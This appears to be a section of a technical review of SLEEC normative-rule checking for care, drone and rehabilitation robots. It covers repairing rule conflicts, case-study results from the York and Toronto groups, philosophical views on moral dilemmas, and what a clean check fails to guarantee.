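Stakeholders have several ways to repair a conflict, and in the Toronto case studies they most often added a rule. The main options for changing existing rules are:

- **Add a defeater**, so that one rule gives way in a stated case.
- **Change a time limit**, so that the robot has time to obey both rules.
- **Narrow a trigger**, which switches off the rule and all its exceptions in a stated case.
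- **Merge the rules**, if they have the same trigger event, and decide which response applies when.
- **Delete a rule** that nobody wants to defend.
- **Rank the rules**, so that both remain and one prevails when they clash.

The York group's R1 and R2 are good candidates for merging, because a fall triggers both. The merged rule could require a call within two minutes unless the emergency level is below L2, in which case it would forbid the call. This would also set a time limit for the worst emergencies. R1's exception for them has none, so under the York convention the robot could delay the call indefinitely.

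ALMI's smoke and fall rules have different trigger events, so merging does not help. The other options have different effects depending on which event comes first. The table assumes that the user falls once and refuses help:

| Repair | Fall, then alarm | Alarm, then fall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the ban on calling from 4 minutes to 1 | no conflict | conflict possible | The robot may call for help soon after a refusal. |
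| Add a fire exception to the fall rule | conflict possible | no conflict | The robot must be able to tell whether there is still a fire. |
| Make both changes | no conflict | no conflict | Both costs apply. |
| Rank the smoke rule above the fall rule | smoke rule prevails | smoke rule prevails | The rule file still fails the check. |
| Delete the ban | no conflict | no conflict | The user's refusal has no protection. |

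The one-minute ban that Calinescu and colleagues chose works if the fall comes first, because the call cannot be due before minute 2. The ban could be longer, since any ban of less than two minutes would have the same effect.

If the alarm comes first, however, the shorter ban does not remove the conflict. Suppose the alarm sounds at minute 0 and the robot waits, as the smoke rule allows. At minute 1½ the user falls and refuses help. The ban lasts until minute 2½, but the call is due by minute 2. With a ban of *d* minutes, the same thing can happen whenever the fall comes in the last *d* minutes before the deadline, so no ban is short enough to prevent it. Both groups' checks would still report a conflict. A realisability check could accept the repair, because a robot that calls as soon as no ban prevents it would always meet the deadline after a single fall.

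A fire exception, `unless smokePresent then CallEmergencySupport within 4 minutes`, could go at the end of the fall rule. It keeps the full four-minute ban when there is no fire and the person refuses help. But the robot checks the exception only at the moment of the fall, so if the alarm sounds a minute later, the exception cannot lift the ban already in force.

The exception also needs a new measure, `smokePresent`, because `SmokeDetectorAlarm` is only an event and the robot has to tell whether there is still smoke when the user falls. The checker would treat the measure and the alarm as unrelated, so it would keep finding traces in which the alarm has sounded but `smokePresent` is false. The team can connect them by stating `when SmokeDetectorAlarm then smokePresent for 10 minutes` in the extended language from Feng and colleagues' 2024 work with GPT-4.

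Unlike the other repairs, ranking the smoke rule above the fall rule lets an alarm override a ban that has already begun, while keeping the ban at its full length when there is no fire. Calinescu and colleagues include such a priority in the software that enforces ALMI's rules at run time, in addition to the shorter ban. But the SLEEC language has no notation for ranking rules, so the checkers cannot take the priority into account.

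### Who makes the choice

No checker can choose between these repairs, because a rule set with no protection for refusal and one that balances refusal against fire safety both pass the conflict check. The choice depends on how much a refusal should count when the user is in danger, and perhaps the neighbours too.

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* that people make this choice and the robot only carries it out. Their example is a care robot whose user refuses medication. Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, while preventing harm favours giving the medication, and the answer may change if the medication is urgent. They map the information used in the decision, such as urgency, and then write the result as rules with defeaters.

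Townsend and colleagues also recommend a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which the stakeholders imagine choosing the rules without knowing which position they will occupy. For ALMI, they might be the person on the floor who has good reasons for refusing help, or someone asleep in the flat upstairs. Townsend and colleagues cite experiments in which this exercise led people to reason more in terms of fairness. They do not claim that it produces the correct answer, and stakeholders may still disagree afterwards. If stakeholders cannot agree on the requirements at all, Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling the robot as a good outcome.

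### Whether a conflict is a fault

Some philosophers would question the assumption so far that a conflict is a defect somebody should remove. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that rules can be consistent even if they sometimes lead to a dilemma. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises.

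Marcus illustrated this with a card game in which two players each turn over a card. Black cards beat red ones, and high cards beat low ones. If a red ace meets a black two, each player wins under one of the rules. The rules are still consistent, because the cards could fall so that no such pair comes up.

ALMI's rules pass this test too, because there is a possible world in which fires never happen close to a refusal of help. But the test is very lenient. The patrol robot's three smoke rules also pass, because there is a possible world without smoke, even though no robot can obey them once there is smoke. The stricter vacuity check rejects all three. A situational conflict is much closer to what Marcus meant by a dilemma.

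Marcus also thought people have a duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that dilemmas arise less often. For ALMI, this suggests a fix outside the rule file. If the smoke detector called the fire service directly, the robot would not have to, and the smoke rule would be unnecessary.

In *Ethical Consistency* (1965), Bernard Williams argued that when two duties conflict and a person acts on one, the other still leaves a remainder, such as regret or a duty to make amends. In later work, which Townsend and colleagues cite, he treated conflict between values as a normal part of human life and not as a sign of confusion.

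A defeater leaves no such remainder, because once the fire exception applies, the fall rule treats the user's refusal as if it had never happened. A robot cannot usefully feel regret, but it can explain to the user why it called. The team could add a rule requiring this: `when CallEmergencySupport and not humanAssents then ExplainCall within 1 minutes`. The rule has to be separate because Feng and colleagues' version of the language allows a fallback after a broken requirement but not after a broken ban.

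AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes an approach in which developers use conflicts to find where they need to make a decision about values. If a team removed every conflict as soon as the checker reported it, without recording why, later teams would not know where those decisions were needed.

### Keeping both rules and ranking them

Another tradition in logic keeps the conflicting rules and uses priorities to decide between them. In *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), the philosopher John Horty treats rules as defaults, which support a conclusion unless something stronger opposes it. The smoke alarm is a reason to call for help and the refusal is a reason not to. Both remain valid reasons, but the one with higher priority prevails. Defeasible deontic logic, which researchers often use to represent legal rules, similarly uses an explicit ranking of rules.

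Ranking the rules lets a team keep each rule short and leave the exceptions to the ranking. The team also needs to rank only the rules that can conflict. But a fixed ranking can fail to separate minor cases from serious ones. If the smoke rule always outranks a refusal, it does so for burnt toast as well as for a house fire, and the team will need exceptions to the ranking.

Unranked rules are a bigger problem. Horty considers two accounts of what the robot ought to do when neither reason is stronger. On the first, it ought to call and also ought not to call, which is a true dilemma. On the second, it ought to either call or not call, which gives it no guidance. The usual, cautious form of defeasible deontic logic derives neither a duty to call nor a duty to refrain.

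A philosopher can leave the conflict unresolved, but by the smoke rule's deadline ALMI will either have called or not, and doing nothing also has consequences. If nobody has decided which rule prevails, the outcome may depend on an accident of programming, such as which rule the software reads first. Marcus and Williams give good reasons not to blame the stakeholders for holding conflicting values, but those reasons do not justify deploying a robot before the stakeholders have decided what it should do when those values clash.

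## What the checks found in case studies

The York and Toronto groups have each tested their tools on rules that lawyers, ethicists and other experts wrote for particular systems. The two main evaluations cover eleven rule sets, all of which had at least one fault. Most faults in the York rule sets were rules that repeated each other, while most in the Toronto rule sets were harms that the rules failed to prevent.

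### Five experts and two robots

Getir Yaman and colleagues recruited five experts, who wrote rules for the firefighting drone and the dressing robot. To see how much the language could express, the researchers encouraged the experts to imagine extra capabilities. The researchers themselves added the four sample rules for the drone and seven rules for the dressing robot that used other parts of the language.

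| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules from the researchers | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after repairs | 9 | 16 |

In a session of about two hours, the researchers showed the experts each pair of rules the tool had reported and asked whether they understood the problem. The experts could then change, merge or remove rules, or leave them alone. They accepted all 39 reports as genuine.

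The drone's rules had so many redundant pairs because several experts wrote much the same rule for the few things it can do. The researchers' sample rules added at least one more pair, since Rule2 is Rule1 with a deadline. Deleting five rules removed most of the redundancies, and the experts dealt with the rest by merging rules and rearranging defeaters. To resolve the conflicts, they deleted two more rules, split another in two, and made the names of events and measures consistent.

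The dressing robot's three conflicts arose because different experts wrote the same rule with different names for the same capability. In an invented example, two copies of the curtain rule require the robot to refuse the request if the user is undressed, but one copy uses the measure `userUnderDressed` and the other uses `userUndressed`. The model checker treats these measures as unrelated, so it can set one to true and the other to false. One copy then requires the robot to open the curtains while the other requires it to refuse.

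The experts deleted one rule from each of the three pairs. They had not disagreed about what the robot should do, and a shared list of names would probably have prevented all three conflicts. (They also deleted three rules to remove redundancies. That would leave 15 rules, not 16, unless one deletion resolved both a conflict and a redundancy.)

### Designs that broke a rule

Getir Yaman and colleagues then checked whether a design for each robot obeyed the repaired rules. Many of the rules concerned capabilities the designs lacked, so only two of the drone's nine rules and five of the dressing robot's 16 were relevant. Each design broke one of its relevant rules.

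The drone broke a rule about its battery. When the battery becomes critical, the drone must go home, unless a person is nearby and the temperature is above a set maximum. In that case, it must sound its alarm. The design sent the drone home without checking for a person, so the design needed to change.

The design did satisfy a revised version of Rule3, `when SoundAlarm and batteryCharged then not GoHome within 5 minutes`. The new condition allows a drone with a low battery to go home after an alarm. But the condition is checked only when the alarm sounds. If the battery is charged at that point but becomes critical a minute later, the drone must stay away for another four minutes. The tool reports no conflict with the battery rule because that rule sets no deadline for going home.

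The dressing robot's failure is harder to interpret. One of its rules applies when the user abandons a dressing attempt. The robot then has two minutes to agree on a new attempt, and if that fails, it must call support, provided the user assents. An engineer had also required every support call to go through within one minute. In the counterexample, the user falls, assents to a call, and then abandons the dressing attempt. The robot must complete the call within a minute, but the rule blocks the event `SupportCalled` for two minutes to leave time for a new attempt. A domain expert agreed that the one-minute deadline was too strict and should be relaxed.

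This repair seems doubtful. In English, the rule does not forbid a call about a fall. It blocks the call only because the York translation disallows a rule's fallback event until the first deadline has passed. Another of the robot's rules requires a call within one minute of a fall if the user assents and there is no emergency, so a longer deadline could break that rule instead. Separate events for calls about falls and calls about dressing would be safer.

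Calinescu and colleagues give a clearer example from a candidate design for ALMI, the home-care robot. The design makes the robot finish its current task before responding to an emergency. In the counterexample, the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon that task and another two to call for help, so it calls one minute later than the fall rule allows.

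### Nine systems and 233 rules

For the Toronto evaluation, Feng and colleagues divided their author team into the method's developers and eight stakeholders. The stakeholders were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. In teams of two to five, they wrote rules for nine systems and reviewed the rules by hand. They then met the developers, ran LEGOS-SLEEC, and decided which of its reports were relevant.

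| System | Stage | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundancies | Over-restrictions | Insufficiencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, home care | deployed | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ASPEN, forest protection | design | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| AutoCar, giving way to emergency vehicles | design | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Body sensor network | prototype | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dressing robot | prototype | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
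| CSI-Cobot, safety of factory robots | prototype | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| DAISY, hospital triage | prototype | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| DPA, checking data-processing agreements | design | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| SafeSCAD, driver attentiveness | prototype | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **233** | **20** | **8** | **2** | **38** |

The tool found no vacuous conflicts, in which a rule can never apply without a breach. The stakeholders rejected only six reports, all about concerns they had worded too generally. Three came from the dressing robot and one each from ALMI, CSI-Cobot and SafeSCAD. Some of the other concerns took a long discussion, such as whether it is bad if patients can disconnect the sensors that track their health.

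The published totals differ. The faults in the table add up to 68, but the paper's table of repairs lists 63, with four fewer for AutoCar and one fewer for the dressing robot. The paper's abstract and the one Feng and colleagues supplied for the conference programme both give 62. That figure could come from subtracting the six rejected concerns from 68, or from subtracting the one SafeSCAD issue that the stakeholders found too complex from 63. Kolyakov and colleagues later reported 40 issues for 233 rules, without a breakdown. The figure of 68 is the most reliable because it matches the separate counts in Feng and colleagues' text.

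The stakeholders made 87 changes to the rules:

| Change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Added a rule | 52 | 60% |
| Refined a rule | 20 | 23% |
| Deleted a rule | 9 | 10% |
| Merged rules | 6 | 7% |

AutoCar accounts for 20 of the added rules. Without it, additions make up 52% of the changes. In SafeSCAD, where conflicts were the most common fault, the stakeholders refined more rules than they added.

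The stakeholders also declared 15 new events or measures, so some repairs gave the system something new to do or detect. For example, according to the University of Toronto's page on *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, they resolved a situational conflict with a new event called `AskCallHelp`. The university publishes the rule sets in two versions, one from before this round of checking and one from after.

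### Why gaps outnumber contradictions

Insufficiencies make up more than half of the 68 faults, and every system had at least one. This is partly because the number of insufficiencies found depends on how many concerns a team lists. The published table counts the concerns that the rules failed to prevent but not those they prevented.

Gaps are also harder to notice by reading than conflicts, because a reader has to imagine the situation that a missing rule would cover, whereas two conflicting rules are both on the page. The York evaluation cannot confirm the pattern because its tool does not check for gaps.

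Both tools look for redundancies and conflicts. The York evaluation found 28 redundancies and 11 conflicts, while the Toronto evaluation found 8 redundancies and 20 conflicts. The way people wrote the rules probably explains much of the difference. York's experts began by working independently, so they repeated one another, whereas Toronto's teams agreed on each rule set before the check. York also counts redundancies in pairs, so a few similar rules can produce many of them.

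A rule set with many exceptions (defeaters) did not necessarily have many conflicts. The Toronto dressing robot had 39 defeaters and one conflict, while SafeSCAD had three defeaters and eight conflicts. Perhaps the exceptions in the dressing robot's rules had already resolved the kind of conflicts that went unnoticed in SafeSCAD's. With only nine systems, this could be chance.

Systems at a later stage of development had fewer faults per rule. The three at the design stage had about 4.7 faults per ten rules, the five prototypes had 2.7, and ALMI had 1. This fits Feng and colleagues' view that the developers of existing systems had already resolved many problems. But the stages overlap a good deal. SafeSCAD, a prototype, had 5.7 faults per ten rules, and DPA, a design, had 1.5.

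Feng and colleagues also conclude that the rules conflict only in highly limited circumstances. Each situational conflict involved two or three rules and depended on two or three measures, out of 20 to 33. Such a conflict is hard to find by eye but not necessarily rare. If it needs particular values for three true-or-false measures, it covers one in eight combinations of values, regardless of the other measures. Timing may limit conflicts more. For instance, ALMI's smoke and fall rules conflict only if the two emergencies happen within a couple of minutes of each other.

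### What manual review missed

Feng and colleagues think they found no vacuous conflicts because the teams had reviewed their rules carefully. Nobody counted the faults before that review, so the nine case studies cannot show how many it removed. A second paper from the same year, about language models, suggests that the review missed many faults.

Feng and colleagues added relations between names in that paper, and these exposed 13 more faults in the same nine rule sets, including almost as many redundancies as the first check had found. Nine of the 13 were in DAISY's rules. The stakeholders had reviewed those rules by hand and knew what the names meant, but had missed these faults.

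The same paper describes an experiment with two pairs of people and two new systems. Casper is a robot that helps people with dementia to live at home, and Tabiat is a smartphone app that keeps doctors informed about patients with chronic lung disease. The participants first wrote and checked rules without the tool. They then swapped systems and repeated the work with it:

| System | Authors | Method | Rules | Faults in the final rules |
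|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabiat | philosopher, psychologist | no guidance, manual check | 19 | 0 |
| Casper | lawyer, doctor | guided writing, manual check | 57 | 36 |
| Tabiat | lawyer, doctor | guided writing, LEGOS-SLEEC | 28 | 0 |
| Casper | philosopher, psychologist | guided writing, LEGOS-SLEEC | 26 | 0 |

The checks found 36 faults in Casper's 57 rules: 22 vacuous conflicts, two situational conflicts and 12 redundancies. (The paper's text gives the total as 34.) The vacuous conflicts mean that more than a third of the rules could never apply without a breach, even though their two writers had also checked them. The guided method led the writers to consider every capability of the robot, so their list was more thorough but much longer. A set of 57 rules contains 1,596 pairs, compared with 171 for a set of 19, and Feng and colleagues judge that checking the longer list by hand was infeasible.

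The experiment cannot show how much the tool helped, because the authors, the system and the method all changed between some of the rows, and each row had only one rule set. The zeros in the last two rows are expected, because the participants kept repairing their rules until the tool found nothing more. This took at least twice as long as guided writing with a manual check. But the participants said that checking for gaps made them more confident that they had written enough rules, and they regretted not doing so the first time.

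### A patient who withdraws consent

The 2024 evaluation found no conflicts in the rules for the body sensor network, but the rules that Silva Junior and colleagues later derived for the same system contained a conflict between outdoor tracking and reduced consent. The difference shows how much the outcome depends on the way people write the rules.

Silva Junior and colleagues took the conflict to a negotiation between two experts in requirements engineering and the engineer responsible for the network. The obvious solution was to stop tracking. The engineer objected that switching off the sensors would compromise the system and defeat its main purpose. The researchers suggest three alternatives for cases like this:

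- remove the patient's identity from the data
- stop sending the data to the central hub
- keep collecting data so that the system remains stable, but suspend its use

The participants agreed to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it whenever a patient consents only to partial tracking. They then removed the rule that restricted outdoor tracking.

That resolves the conflict but changes what the patient's decision achieves. The original goal was to monitor only the vital signs that the patient had authorised. Under the new policy, the network may continue to collect the other data as long as it anonymises them. Some patients might accept this, while others might object to the monitoring itself. The diagnosis helped three engineers find this compromise, but they could not tell from it whether the people affected would agree. No patient, lawyer or ethicist took part in the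 negotiation, although the goal's own description classes it as a legal, ethical and social requirement.

### How strong the evidence is

Stakeholders confirmed nearly all the faults that the tools reported, which is good evidence that the tools raise few false alarms but does not show how many faults they miss. Getir Yaman and colleagues asked the experts and their own team to search by hand for missed conflicts and redundancies, and they describe none. But the experts were checking rules they had written themselves, and the Casper experiment shows how unreliable such a search can be. In a later study, *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, researchers planted faults but measured how quickly people repaired them. A similar study could measure how many planted faults each tool detects.

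The people involved also had ties to the projects. In both Toronto papers, the rule writers were co-authors, although Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the method's developers. The York researchers recruited their experts for the study and wrote 11 of the 38 rules themselves. Neither main evaluation had a comparison group that repaired its rules without a tool, and Feng and colleagues leave that comparison for future work.

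Participants' comments were mostly favourable. York's experts liked the editor and asked for better explanations of what causes a conflict. Toronto's stakeholders wanted suggested repairs and would have preferred to use the tool while writing. They estimated that skipping the manual review would have saved at least ten of the roughly 140 hours the project spent on the nine case studies. That may be true, but some faults, such as two names for the same action, are easier for a person to spot.

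There is very little evidence from systems in everyday use. Feng and colleagues list ALMI as the only deployed system of the nine, but Calinescu and colleagues describe it as a prototype. The tools may work just as well for a commercial product, but it could have far more rules, and the people writing those rules might have less time to discuss them.

Use of SLEEC rules has spread a little beyond York and Toronto, to Assadi and Inverardi, De Sanctis and colleagues, and the Brasília team, although three of the Brasília study's five authors had also worked on the 2024 evaluation. None of these publications describes a hospital, company or regulator using the checks on rules for its own system.

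## What a clean result does not show

A clean result means a tool found none of the faults it looks for in the rules as written. It does not show that the rules mean what their authors intended, or that the robot will obey them.

### Rules with the wrong meaning

Under the dressing robot's rule about falls, `when UserFallen then SupportCalled within 1 minutes unless not assentToSupportCalls unless emergency`, the robot should need the user's assent to call for support, except in an emergency. But the last exception has no response attached, and Calinescu and colleagues state that a rule does not apply at all when such an exception holds. The rule therefore requires nothing in the cases where a call matters most:

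| Emergency? | Does the user assent? | Intended duty | Duty under the definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | call within a minute | call within a minute |
| no | no | none | none |
| yes | yes | call within a minute | none |
| yes | no | call within a minute | none |

Getir Yaman and colleagues compared five rules, including this one, with a design for the robot, and their tool confirmed that the design satisfies this rule. By their description, the robot calls support after a fall if the user assents. An unconscious user might therefore get no call in an emergency, and the design would still pass the check.

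A conflict check cannot find this fault, because the rule contradicts nothing. Listing the right purpose would not help, because the rule allows the robot to call for support. The team would have to list the failure as a concern: `exists UserFallen and emergency while not SupportCalled within 1 minutes`. A trace with no call obeys the rule and satisfies the concern, so LEGOS-SLEEC would report it.

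The other reading of stacked exceptions has its own traps. De Sanctis and colleagues wrote rules for a robot that supervises exercise for patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. If the patient is not exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute's rest. The rule has three exceptions:

- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they want to go on.
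- If the exercise has caused physical problems, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

Their software uses the nested reading, so the last exception counts only if the first two also hold. If a patient finishes every repetition and then feels unwell, the rule requires the robot to show the next exercise, whereas under the York reading the robot would alert the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order so that the robot can distinguish a lack of motivation from a physical problem, and they leave severe problems to the robot's ordinary software. That reasoning applies to a patient who stops early, but not to one who has finished every repetition.

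### Facts that nobody wrote down

The dressing robot's experts ran into conflicts because they used different names for the same capability. Different names can also hide a conflict. For example, one rule might require `CallSupport` within a minute of a fall, while another forbids `ContactHelpline` for ten minutes if the user refuses help. If both names refer to the same phone call, the robot cannot obey both rules when a user falls and immediately refuses help, but the tools will not report a conflict.

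An analysis can also miss a conflict between actions that physically exclude each other. One rule may require the rehabilitation robot to close a door for privacy, while another requires it to open the door because the room is too warm. The analysis tools used by De Sanctis and colleagues check for rules that set one variable to two different values. That check would miss this conflict, because opening and closing are separate variables and each rule sets its own to "true". They therefore added an invariant, a statement that must hold in every state, which says that the robot is never obliged to open and close the door at the same time.

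With time limits, a fact like this needs a duration as well. Here are two invented rules:

- `when SessionStarted and privacyPreferred then CloseDoor within 1 minutes`
- `when SessionStarted and roomTooWarm then OpenDoor within 1 minutes`

A robot can obey both rules by closing the door and opening it again ten seconds later. For both groups' tools to report a conflict, the team has to state how long the door must stay closed or open, for example with `when CloseDoor then not OpenDoor within 30 minutes` and a matching rule for opening. Stating that the two events never happen at the same instant would not help, because here they happen ten seconds apart.

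Somebody has to think of each such fact. Twenty events form 190 pairs, most of them harmless. A language model can suggest candidates, but stakeholders accepted only about half of those GPT-4 suggested for the Toronto group.

### Vague words and unreliable sensors

A checker treats "highly distressed" as either true or false, but distress comes in degrees and the robot has to estimate it. Assadi and Inverardi propose handling this with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

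They begin by giving each kind of garment a score. The user counts as dressed if the total reaches a threshold, 0.8 in their example. A dress scores 1, trousers 0.5 and a T-shirt 0.4. Extra garments of the same kind, such as a second pair of socks, add nothing. A user in trousers and a T-shirt scores 0.9 and counts as dressed, while a user wearing one sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11) scores 0.23 and counts as undressed.

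Distress takes more work. The software starts from the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature:

1. It works out how far each reading counts as low, medium or high, and how far the user counts as young, middle-aged or old.
2. It applies a table of fuzzy rules, such as "if the user is old and all three readings are high, distress is high". Each rule gets a weight, which is the smallest degree among its conditions.
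3. It takes the weighted average of the results, with low distress worth 0.2, medium 0.5 and high 0.8.
4. If the average is above 0.6, the user counts as highly distressed.

In the published example the score is 0.635, so the robot opens the curtains even though the user is undressed. Assadi and Inverardi leave out the arithmetic, but a weight of 0.55 for medium distress and 0.45 for high distress would give that score:

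(0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8) / (0.55 + 0.45) = 0.635

With these weights, the evidence for medium distress is stronger. Assadi and Inverardi justify the threshold of 0.6 by saying that high distress dominates above it. But if the only results are medium and high, high distress outweighs medium only above 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8. The fuzzy calculation makes the judgement explicit, but somebody still has to choose the threshold, and here raising it by 0.05 would keep the user's curtains closed and preserve their privacy.

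The table of fuzzy rules contains many more judgements. Assadi and Inverardi count up to 243 possible rules, which includes every possible result for each of the 81 combinations of inputs. A working table needs one result per combination.

The existing tools can still check the curtain rule because the final answer is still yes or no. They would not examine the table, the threshold or the program that computes the answer, so an error in that program would go unnoticed. The published pseudocode for clothing seems to contain such an error. If its input is just the trousers and the T-shirt, it adds the trousers, uses its second and last step to take them off the list, and stops at 0.5. It would class this user as undressed, although the formula gives 0.9.

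Including the calculation in the check would take a model checker a lot of computation. If heart rate runs from 40 to 200, blood pressure from 80 to 200, and temperature from 34 to 41 degrees in steps of 0.1, there are about 1.4 million combinations of readings, compared with two values for a true-or-false measure. A satisfiability checker would probably work better because it does not have to list every combination.

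Fuzzy logic also does not account for faulty readings, so a loose smart watch can produce a precise score that is wrong. Getir Yaman and colleagues plan to add probabilities to the SLEEC language so that rule writers can describe this kind of uncertainty.

A repaired rule set can pass every check and still fail if the robot makes a sensing error. ALMI's revised fall rule bans an emergency call for one minute if a responsive user does not assent. If the robot asks "Are you okay?" and mistakes a voice on the television for an answer, it will treat an unconscious user as a responsive one who has not assented. The exception then replaces the duty to call, and the duty does not return when the ban ends, so the robot could leave that person on the floor. Requiring the robot to ask again every minute would give it more chances to detect the mistake.

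### Harms and people left out

The rehabilitation robot has a rule to encourage patients who complain of being tired while they exercise, unless they prefer to exercise in silence. The rule does not take blood glucose into account, although these patients have diabetes and tiredness can be a sign of low blood sugar. The robot receives glucose readings from a smart watch, and another of its rules lets a patient with low glucose have a snack outside mealtimes.

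One possible concern is that the robot urges a patient with low glucose to continue when they complain of tiredness. If nobody lists this concern, a check for insufficiency will not test for it. In De Sanctis and colleagues' framework, a situation counts as ethically sound when it triggers no rule, but this assumes that the rules are complete. They acknowledge that an incomplete rule set can let the robot reach an ethically unacceptable state.

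The researchers asked four experts to review the rules, and one suggested the rule about tiredness. All four were computer science academics who had published on SLEEC rules, and the researchers chose them partly because they were easy to reach. The reviewers knew the method well and improved several rules, but a nurse or a patient might have asked about glucose.

Experts can also disagree about what a rule protects. One reviewer thought that the exception for sharing data without consent reflected a legal requirement, while two others thought it protected autonomy. The researchers sided with the first. The disagreement affected only the rule's label, but a similar one could change what a robot does.

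Involving users earlier would help, because they can raise objections that no checker would find. Calinescu and colleagues report that potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped define what the ALMI robot should do. Silva Junior and colleagues recommend participatory methods such as prototypes and repeated feedback. A small group of users may still leave out people with different needs.

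Consistent rules can also be unfair. Under one rule, the dressing robot chooses a garment based on the user's dress preference and gender, unless the user says otherwise. Getir Yaman and colleagues list this rule under respect for cultural norms. Two users with the same preference might get different clothes because of their gender, and a user who finds it hard to speak might not be able to object.

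A general fairness requirement would compare how the robot treats two users who differ only in gender. The SLEEC language cannot express this comparison because each concern describes a single course of events. A team can list a particular unfair outcome as a concern, but only after recognising that it is unfair.

### Whether the design obeys the rules

The York toolkit can compare the rules with a design before anyone builds the robot. Engineers draw the design as a diagram of states and transitions in RoboChart, a modelling language for robots, and software translates it into the same process notation as the rules. To check a rule, the tool takes every sequence of events that the design allows, ignores events that the rule does not mention, and tests whether the rule allows the rest with the same timing and the same values for the measures.

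Getir Yaman and colleagues demonstrate this with the drone and its original Rule3, which forbids flying home for five minutes after an alarm. In the counterexample, the drone starts its camera near a person while its battery is not sufficiently charged, and sounds the alarm. One second later the battery becomes critical and the drone flies home. The camera is irrelevant to Rule3, so the tool checks only the alarm, the one-second delay and the flight home against the rule, and finds a breach.

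These checks took 14 seconds for the drone and about 14 minutes for the dressing robot. They covered only rules whose events all appear in the design, which left out most of each robot's rules. Leaving out a rule is harmless if its trigger can never occur. But if the robot can detect a fall and has no way to call for help, it cannot obey a rule that requires a call after a fall, and the compliance check would skip that rule. The team should treat such a rule as evidence of a missing capability.

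Rules without deadlines are also very easy to satisfy. Under the York definitions, a drone could hover until its battery ran out without breaking its rule about going home.

A compliance result applies to the model of the robot. Calinescu and colleagues note that existing tools can generate code from a RoboChart model, which reduces the risk of mistakes in translation. Speech recognition and other learned components can still behave in ways the model leaves out.

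### Enforcing the rules while the robot runs

Run-time enforcement adds software that monitors the robot and intervenes when a rule applies. In SLEEC@run.time, one component turns sensor data into conditions such as "the room is too warm". A second runs the rules to determine what the robot must do. A third turns each obligation into tasks, which take precedence over the robot's planned tasks.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested the system with 750 random combinations of conditions, and it produced the expected obligation every time. It took 76 milliseconds on average, less than two of which were spent running the rules. The time to run the rules grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, but was still only about 15 milliseconds for a rule set the size of AutoCar's, the largest of the Toronto case studies.

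The tests show that the software applies the rules as its designers defined them, but they cannot show that the rules are right, because the expected answers came from the same definitions. The tests also used simulated conditions instead of sensor readings, so they did not cover sensing errors. The researchers demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype does not yet enforce deadlines, and ALMI's conflict between smoke and falls depends entirely on them.

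A team also has to make sure the checker and the enforcement software interpret the rules in the same way. *A Process to Enforce Ethical Requirements of Autonomous Systems at Runtime* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) uses the drone's camera rule as its example. Under the York definitions, the drone has no duty to sound its alarm above 35 degrees. The published enforcement code first tests whether a person is nearby, and if nobody is, it requires the alarm at any temperature. With Rule3 also in force, that extra alarm would keep the drone away from its base for five minutes. A clean result under the York definitions therefore does not apply to this software.

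In *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) build the rules into the robot's program. Each response becomes a different version of the same task, and the program switches between versions as the situation changes. They describe the exception in force as the last one whose condition holds, which matches the York reading, but their formula also requires all the earlier conditions to hold, which is the nested reading. In their curtain rule, the robot warns a distressed user before it opens the curtains. A user who is dressed and distressed would get the warning under the description, but not under the formula.

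Each system controls a single robot. Two robots could each have a clean rule set and still conflict, for instance if one closed a door for privacy and the other opened it to cool the room. A team could check for such conflicts by combining the two rule sets, if it used the same event names in both and added the facts about the door.

### Rules and preferences that change

A check applies only to the version of the rules that was checked. Suppose ALMI's user wants a refusal of help to hold for three minutes instead of one. If the smoke alarm sounds within a minute of the fall, the ban covers the whole two minutes allowed for the emergency call, so the old conflict returns. The user probably doesn't know that this change affects the smoke rule.

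The model checker tests only the value it receives for the ban's length, even if that length is a constant the team sets at deployment. It is safer to decide in advance which lengths a user may choose and to check each of them. Silva Junior and colleagues similarly distinguish hard constraints, such as safety, which must not change, from values such as privacy, which the system may balance within fixed limits.

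SLEEC@run.time can load a new version of the rules while the robot is working, and its designers intend each revision to be analyzed first. Checking every change seems practical, since LEGOS-SLEEC needed less than a minute for each of its case studies. But if a user refused help two minutes ago under a four-minute ban, and the new version shortens the ban to one minute, the team also has to decide whether the old ban still applies. The published checks don't cover this case because they assume that the same rules hold throughout a trace.

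People's decisions can also change while the rules stay the same, as when a patient withdraws part of their consent during outdoor monitoring. Silva Junior and colleagues want people to be able to step in at run time if the system cannot resolve the resulting conflict. This suits decisions that can wait for a reply, but a robot beside someone on the floor may not have time to wait.

### Checking as one stage of a process

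The researchers who built these tools do not claim that a clean result proves a robot is ethical. Calinescu and colleagues make the checks the third stage of a five-stage process. The development team first specifies what the system can do, then works out the rules with stakeholders. After the checks, it builds the rules into the system and verifies that the system complies. The team can return to an earlier stage at any point, and it should not deploy the system if it cannot complete every stage.

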